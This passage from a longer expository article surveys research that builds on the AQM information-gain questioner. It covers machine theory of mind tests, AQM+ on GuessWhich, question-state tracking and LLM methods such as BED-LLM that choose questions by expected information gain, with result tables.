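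"Machine Theory of Mind" calls what its network has learned about agents in general a "general theory of mind", and what the network infers about one agent an "agent-specific theory of mind". AQM's answer model corresponds to the first, but AQM has no equivalent of the second.

They also gave ToMnet a version of the Sally-Anne test, a standard test of false beliefs. Sally leaves an object somewhere, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and a child has to say where Sally thinks it is. In the grid version, an agent saw its favorite object but had to go somewhere else first, and the objects sometimes changed places in the meantime. ToMnet received the whole grid as input, and it correctly predicted that an agent that had not seen the change would head back toward the old location.

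Researchers disagree about how much this proves. A replication in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) also predicted movements accurately, but the researchers attribute this mainly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which showed false-belief situations. Rabinowitz and colleagues had anticipated part of that objection by showing that their own network made similar predictions when its training included no such situations.

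ToMnet only observes other agents, whereas AQM uses its predictions to choose its questions. *Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Neubig and Bisk, 2021) combines the two approaches. In its game, a machine speaker describes a photograph and a machine listener picks it out of ten. Each listener has a limited vocabulary spread unevenly over ten languages, and the speaker is not told which languages the listener understands. The speaker chooses from 50 possible descriptions the one that its model of the listener predicts will work. After each round, it updates the model using the listener's choices so far.

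| Speaker's model of the listener | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 37.38% |
| Fixed | 42.83% |
| Adapts during the session | 58.19% |
| Exact copy of the listener | 91.20% |

The speaker with the fixed model is comparable to AQM. Adapting over sessions of 20 rounds added another 15 points, which suggests that a fixed model does much worse when partners vary. These listeners varied far more than most human partners would, since some barely shared a language, so the benefit of adapting to people might be much smaller.

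There is little sign that AQM influenced this research. Zhu and colleagues do not cite it. The overview of machine theory of mind in *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (Bara, Ma and colleagues, 2023) discusses Rabinowitz and Zhu but not AQM. Lee and colleagues do not cite Rabinowitz, whose paper appeared in the same month as the first version of theirs. The papers that build on AQM, such as those by Chang and Peng and by Cai and colleagues, are about visual dialogue.

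### How researchers test theory of mind now

Most recent tests of theory of mind are for large language models. Many are written variations on the Sally-Anne story, and Wagner and colleagues object that these are logic puzzles. The model reads about other people, the question makes it obvious that somebody's beliefs matter, and there is one correct answer. A typical prompt in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the model a passage and a question and asks for a single letter from A to D. Wagner and colleagues want tests in which the model takes part in the interaction. AQM does take part in an interaction, though it would fail the written tests because it cannot read a story.

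The written tests can still be hard. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories that models get wrong. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, both from 2024, scored only slightly above chance on its stories.

In *DialToM*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) separated two abilities that AQM combines. They first asked 14 models what a speaker in a real counseling, emotional support or fundraising conversation believed, wanted or felt. Most chose the right answer at least 80% of the time. The models then received only a description of the speaker's state of mind and had to choose which of four continuations followed from it. Most scored near or below chance. GPT-5 got around 16%, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 83%.

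Scores below the 25% expected from guessing suggest that the wrong options were especially tempting. When Yadav and colleagues replaced them with unrelated passages, the other models scored far higher. The human comparison used only 20 questions. A professional counselor got all of them right, and a second expert got 80%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not hold for current ones.

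*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) comes closer to AQM's situation. One player questions another to find out which of two boxes contains a treasure, and the other may help or mislead depending on whether they like the questioner. Suppose that half of these informants answer truthfully and the other half lie about everything. An AQM answer model trained on all of them would predict yes half the time whichever box held the treasure, so no question about the treasure would have any information gain. Asking "Are there two boxes?" would have none either, because the reply doesn't depend on where the treasure is. Yet asking it first would reveal whether the informant is a liar, and one more question would then settle which box to open.

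## Where the questions come from, and how later systems extended the method

In its main experiments, AQM chose its questions from a list of 200 written by people and never wrote its own. Lee and colleagues fixed the list before play began, without regard to the picture.

The simplest way to fill the list was to draw questions at random. Human players tend to ask similar questions, so a random list contains many near-duplicates. A second version removed them by allowing no two questions that had the same answer more than 95% of the time. Because the rule compares answers rather than wording, it can treat "Is it a person?" and "Is it human?" as the same question. It also limits the number of questions about rare objects. The answer to both "Is it a zebra?" and "Is it a toaster?" is almost always no, so only one of them could stay.

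In a third version, the supervised network of de Vries and colleagues generated its 100 most probable opening questions for each picture, and AQM chose from this list for the rest of the game.

| Candidate questions | Answer model learned from | 2 questions | 5 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, random | Human answers | – | 65.66% |
| Human, filtered | Human answers | – | 66.73% |
| Human, filtered | Answerer's replies | 49.79% | 72.89% |
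| Written for the picture | Answerer's replies | 51.07% | 70.74% |

Filtering raised the score by about one point, and the margins of error overlap. Lee and colleagues write that filtering improved dialogue quality, whereas learning from the answerer's replies raised the score a lot without improving quality much. They support this with a few example games and did not measure quality.

The questions written by the network did slightly better after two turns and slightly worse after five. They suited the picture better. One was "Is it the person holding the cake?" Some joined two objects, as in "Is it the person or the fire hydrant?", which can divide a scene more evenly than a question about either object alone. But the network wrote all of them for the first turn, before any answers came in, and nothing filtered out the duplicates. In one printed game, four of the five questions asked whether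 the target was human. Lee and colleagues expected better results from a network that wrote new questions at every turn.

### What the reviewers thought

The three anonymous NeurIPS reviewers disagreed about Lee and colleagues' paper. The first found the method novel and the paper clear and thorough, and recommended publication. The second called the paper "terribly hard to follow" and at first thought the conference would not benefit from it in that form, but raised the score to 6 after reading the authors' reply.

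The third reviewer's main concern was that the answers were too simple. The answerer said yes or no in one task and gave a number in the other, but the reviewer thought a model of the answerer should be most useful when the answerer's language is rich. The second reviewer asked why Lee, Heo and Zhang had not tried Visual Dialog, a dataset in which people answer questions about pictures in sentences.

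### AQM+ and answers in sentences

In 2019, Lee and four colleagues at Naver, without Zhang, used that dataset for AQM+. They do not mention the reviews, but their system addresses the objection about one-word replies by working with answers in sentences. They tested it on GuessWhich, the game that Chattopadhyay and colleagues had people play, with a pool of 9,628 images. The questioner starts with a machine-written caption of the target image and asks ten questions, which a machine answers.

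The original method cannot play this game. Its formula has a term for every target and every possible answer, and there is no limit to the number of possible sentences. Even with only 100 permitted answers and 20 candidate questions, each turn would require about 19 million terms. AQM+ therefore works with a small sample at each turn:

1. It keeps the 20 images with the highest posterior. At the start of the game, the posterior depends on how well each image fits the caption.
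2. A supervised network writes the 20 most probable next questions, given the caption and the dialogue so far.
3. For each of the 400 pairs of a question and an image, the answer model writes its most probable answer. Each question now has up to 20 possible answers.
4. AQM+ computes the information gain of each question over these images and answers, after rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This takes 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 terms.
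5. It asks the question with the highest gain and uses the reply to update the posterior of all 9,628 images.

The target is probably often missing from the 20 images that the questions are meant to separate, since its average rank after the caption is 438th. It can still rise in rank at the last step, because every reply changes the probability of every image. Lee and the Naver team also tried 40 each of images, questions and answers instead of 20, but this required eight times as many terms and hardly improved the result.

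The usual score in GuessWhich is the percentage of images that the questioner ranks below the target, averaged over games. These are the scores after ten questions, with the average rank they imply:

| Questioner | Score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only, no questions | 95.45 | 438th |
| Reinforcement learning (both players) | 95.69 | 415th |
| Supervised learning | 95.72 | 412th |
| Supervised questions, AQM+'s guesser (human answers) | 96.37 | 349th |
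| AQM+ (human answers) | 97.17 | 272nd |
| AQM+ (answerer's replies) | 98.25 | 168th |
| AQM+ (exact copy of the answerer) | 99.22 | 75th |

The rivals gained almost nothing from ten questions, while AQM+ moved the target from about 438th place to about 168th. The rivals gained more under their original training settings, which gave the caption less weight and left more for the dialogue to add. Under those settings, reinforcement learning reached 93.3 and AQM+ reached 97.45.

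The fourth row reports a combination that the 2018 experiments never tried, a rival method's questions with AQM's guesser. Both parts of AQM helped, by similar amounts. With the same supervised way of writing questions, switching to AQM's guesser moved the target up about 60 places. Choosing the questions by information gain moved it up nearly 80 more.

Because AQM+ drops the independence assumption, its answer model can predict a no to "Is it on the left?" when the answerer has just said something is on the right. This change made little difference, as removing the dialogue history lowered the score by only 0.2 to 0.6 points.

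Writing new questions at every turn mattered more. Many questions in GuessWhat?! work for almost any picture, such as whether the target is human or on the left, but few in GuessWhich do. With a list taken from the training data, AQM+ asked about the words on a bus when the target was a picture of a bird on a rock, and the machine answerer replied that there were some. With a list written only at the first turn, it asked "what kind of lake?" five times in the same game. These first-turn lists gave worse results than asking the supervised network's own questions, unless the answer model was an exact copy of the answerer.

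AQM+ took about three seconds to produce a question, compared with 0.1 seconds for the supervised network. Even 168th place is far from identifying the image, partly because the answerer's replies often contain little information about the picture. An answerer of this kind picked the right reply from 100 options 41.2% of the time when given only the question, and only 45.5% of the time when also given the picture and the dialogue.

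### Trained questioners that keep track

Other researchers continued to train networks to write their own questions for GuessWhat?!, and some gave these networks a substitute for AQM's posterior. Shukla and colleagues, who cite AQM, tried using information gain as a reward and, in another version, adding it to the training objective alongside a reward for winning. The version with the added objective found 65.79% of targets in new pictures and repeated 0.36 questions per game, against 0.82 for the reinforcement-learning questioner of Strub and colleagues. The version with information gain as the reward repeated 0.27.

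Pang and Wang (2019), in *Visual Dialogue State Tracking for Question Generation*, also cite AQM. Their questioner assigns an attention weight to each of 36 regions of the picture, which determines how much that region influences the next question. The weights start equal. After each reply, a network estimates how relevant each region now is, and the program multiplies the weights by these estimates and rescales them. This update resembles Bayes' rule, but the estimates do not come from predicting the answerer's replies, and a separate network makes the final guess.

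This tracking greatly reduced repetition. A question was repeated in 21.9% of games, compared with 52.19% for the best earlier system in the comparison and 96.47% for Strub and colleagues' system. The questioner also learned to ask what kind of thing the target is until the answer is yes, then ask about details such as its position. It followed this routine in 67.88% of its games, while people did so in 22.38% of theirs.

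Pang and Wang's questioner found 64.44% of targets in new pictures after five questions and 67.73% after eight. They call this the state of the art, but their table omits AQM, which had found 72.89% after five. AQM had the advantage of human-written questions and an answer model trained on its partner's replies, so the scores do not show which approach is better. The scores are also dated, since they come from small networks of 2018 and 2019.

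### Language models that compute information gain

AQM had to obtain possible targets, candidate questions and predicted answers separately, but a large language model can supply all three. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) use one this way to play Twenty Questions without a starting list of targets. They do not cite AQM. Their way of choosing questions comes from Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics that chooses experiments by how much they should reveal, and they trace its measure of information to a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley.

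At each turn, BED-LLM does the following:

1. The language model lists possible targets that fit the answers so far. The aim is to have at least 15, and the prompt asks for variety.
2. The same model checks each target against every earlier question. If it gives the answer actually received a probability below 0.2, the program drops that target. The remaining targets all count as equally likely.
3. The model writes 15 candidate questions that should divide these targets into roughly equal groups.
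4. For every target and question, the program reads off the probability that the model gives to each possible answer. It uses these probabilities to compute the information gain, and asks the question with the highest value.
5. If only one target is left, it guesses that one.

The fourth step is AQM's calculation. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate it with a game about a famous man born in the 20th century, using made-up values in bits, where 1 is the most that a yes/no question can yield. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an uncertainty of 0.97. Knowing who the person is would reduce this to 0.17, so the information gain is 0.80. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has an uncertainty of 0.89, but knowing who the person is would reduce this only to 0.88, so the information gain is 0.01.

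Most earlier language-model questioners left out the subtraction, which AQM's formula had included since 2018. They were built on the assumption that each target determines the answer, and they looked for the question whose answer was most uncertain or that split the targets most evenly. Such a method would rate the question about metal almost as highly as the one about Europe.

Choudhury and colleagues tested six language models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things. Another copy of the same model gave the answers. The averages over all 18 combinations show how much each part contributed:

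| How the model chose its questions | Targets found within 20 questions |
|---|---|
| Asked whatever it thought best | 30.3% |
| Reasoned in writing before asking | 39.5% |
| Chose from BED-LLM's candidate questions by its own judgment | 38.6% |
| Most even split of the possible targets | 55.4% |
| Most uncertain answer, without the subtraction | 57.6% |
| Information gain (BED-LLM) | 70.7% |
| Information gain, without checking targets against earlier answers | 26.8% |

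The subtraction added 13 points. Checking the targets added far more, because language models do not reliably take earlier answers into account. After an answer established that the person was male, GPT-4o-mini still proposed Rosa Parks and Angela Davis. All six models date from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

The check is also the main difference from AQM's update, which never rules an object out. BED-LLM can permanently lose the target if the answerer gives one reply to which the model assigns a very low probability. But it is much less prone than AQM to repeating questions, because most of the remaining candidate targets would lead to the same answers as before, so asking again has almost no expected gain.

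Like AQM, BED-LLM ignores the earlier dialogue when it predicts an answer. When Choudhury and colleagues included it, the results were worse in 13 of 15 comparisons. They suspect that the extra text distorts the model's probabilities.

BED-LLM assumes that the answerer will reply as its own language model would, whereas the best version of AQM learned about its partner before the game. Choudhury and colleagues also tested BED-LLM with different models as questioner and answerer, and it still outperformed the simpler methods. In a second task, the questioner asked five multiple-choice questions about a simulated person's taste in films and then recommended ten films. BED-LLM's recommendations earned somewhat higher ratings, but a language model played the person and gave the ratings. As in the AQM experiments, there were no human answerers.

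The calculation is slow. With one of the larger models, the 100 games about animals took two and a half hours, compared with 26 minutes when the model simply asked its own questions.

### Training the skill into the model

Two groups tried in 2026 to do this calculation only during training, so that models could ask questions without it. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, trained two small language models on Twenty Questions by reinforcement learning. They rewarded each question for its information gain, computed as in BED-LLM, and for any correct guess within three turns. For the first half of training they rewarded only correct guesses, because the models had rarely named a target.

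The 7-billion-parameter model more than doubled its success rate on kinds of target absent from its training. The 14-billion-parameter model improved by only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. Both ran at least 25 times faster than BED-LLM and beat it in two of four comparisons. In one of those, BED-LLM did worse than the untrained model, which never happened in Choudhury and colleagues' own tests. Hartmann and colleagues used a reimplementation and different models, so it is hard to say why.

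They also tested the trained models as doctors questioning a simulated patient. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the larger one's stayed at about 54%. This is weak evidence that the skill carries over to other tasks. They also did not separate the effects of the two rewards, so the improvement at Twenty Questions may come more from the reward for correct guesses than from the one for information gain.

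Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, used imitation instead, with a conventional program that works much like AQM as the teacher. The program has a form of AQM's problem with repetition. In a task about films, the program models a consistent answerer as slightly random, and on 6% of turns it asks again about a pair of films it has already compared.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024, on records of the teacher's games. One version learned to produce only the questions and final answers. Another also learned to write down the teacher's current beliefs before each question.

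| Task | Untrained | Questions only | Questions and beliefs | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden logic circuits fully worked out | 0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Best of 40 films recommended | 3.2% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Average attempts to find a secret word | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Copying the teacher's questions was enough for the circuits, because the answers make up most of the solution. With the films, the model also had to infer a person's tastes from the answers, and it mostly failed unless it had learned to write out the beliefs. The choice of question also mattered. When the teacher asked random questions about the circuits, the model that copied them solved only 50% of the circuits.

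The skill did not carry over to new tasks. Li and colleagues trained the model on two of the puzzles and tested it on the third, in all three combinations. On the new puzzle, it did no better than the untrained model, and in one case it did worse.
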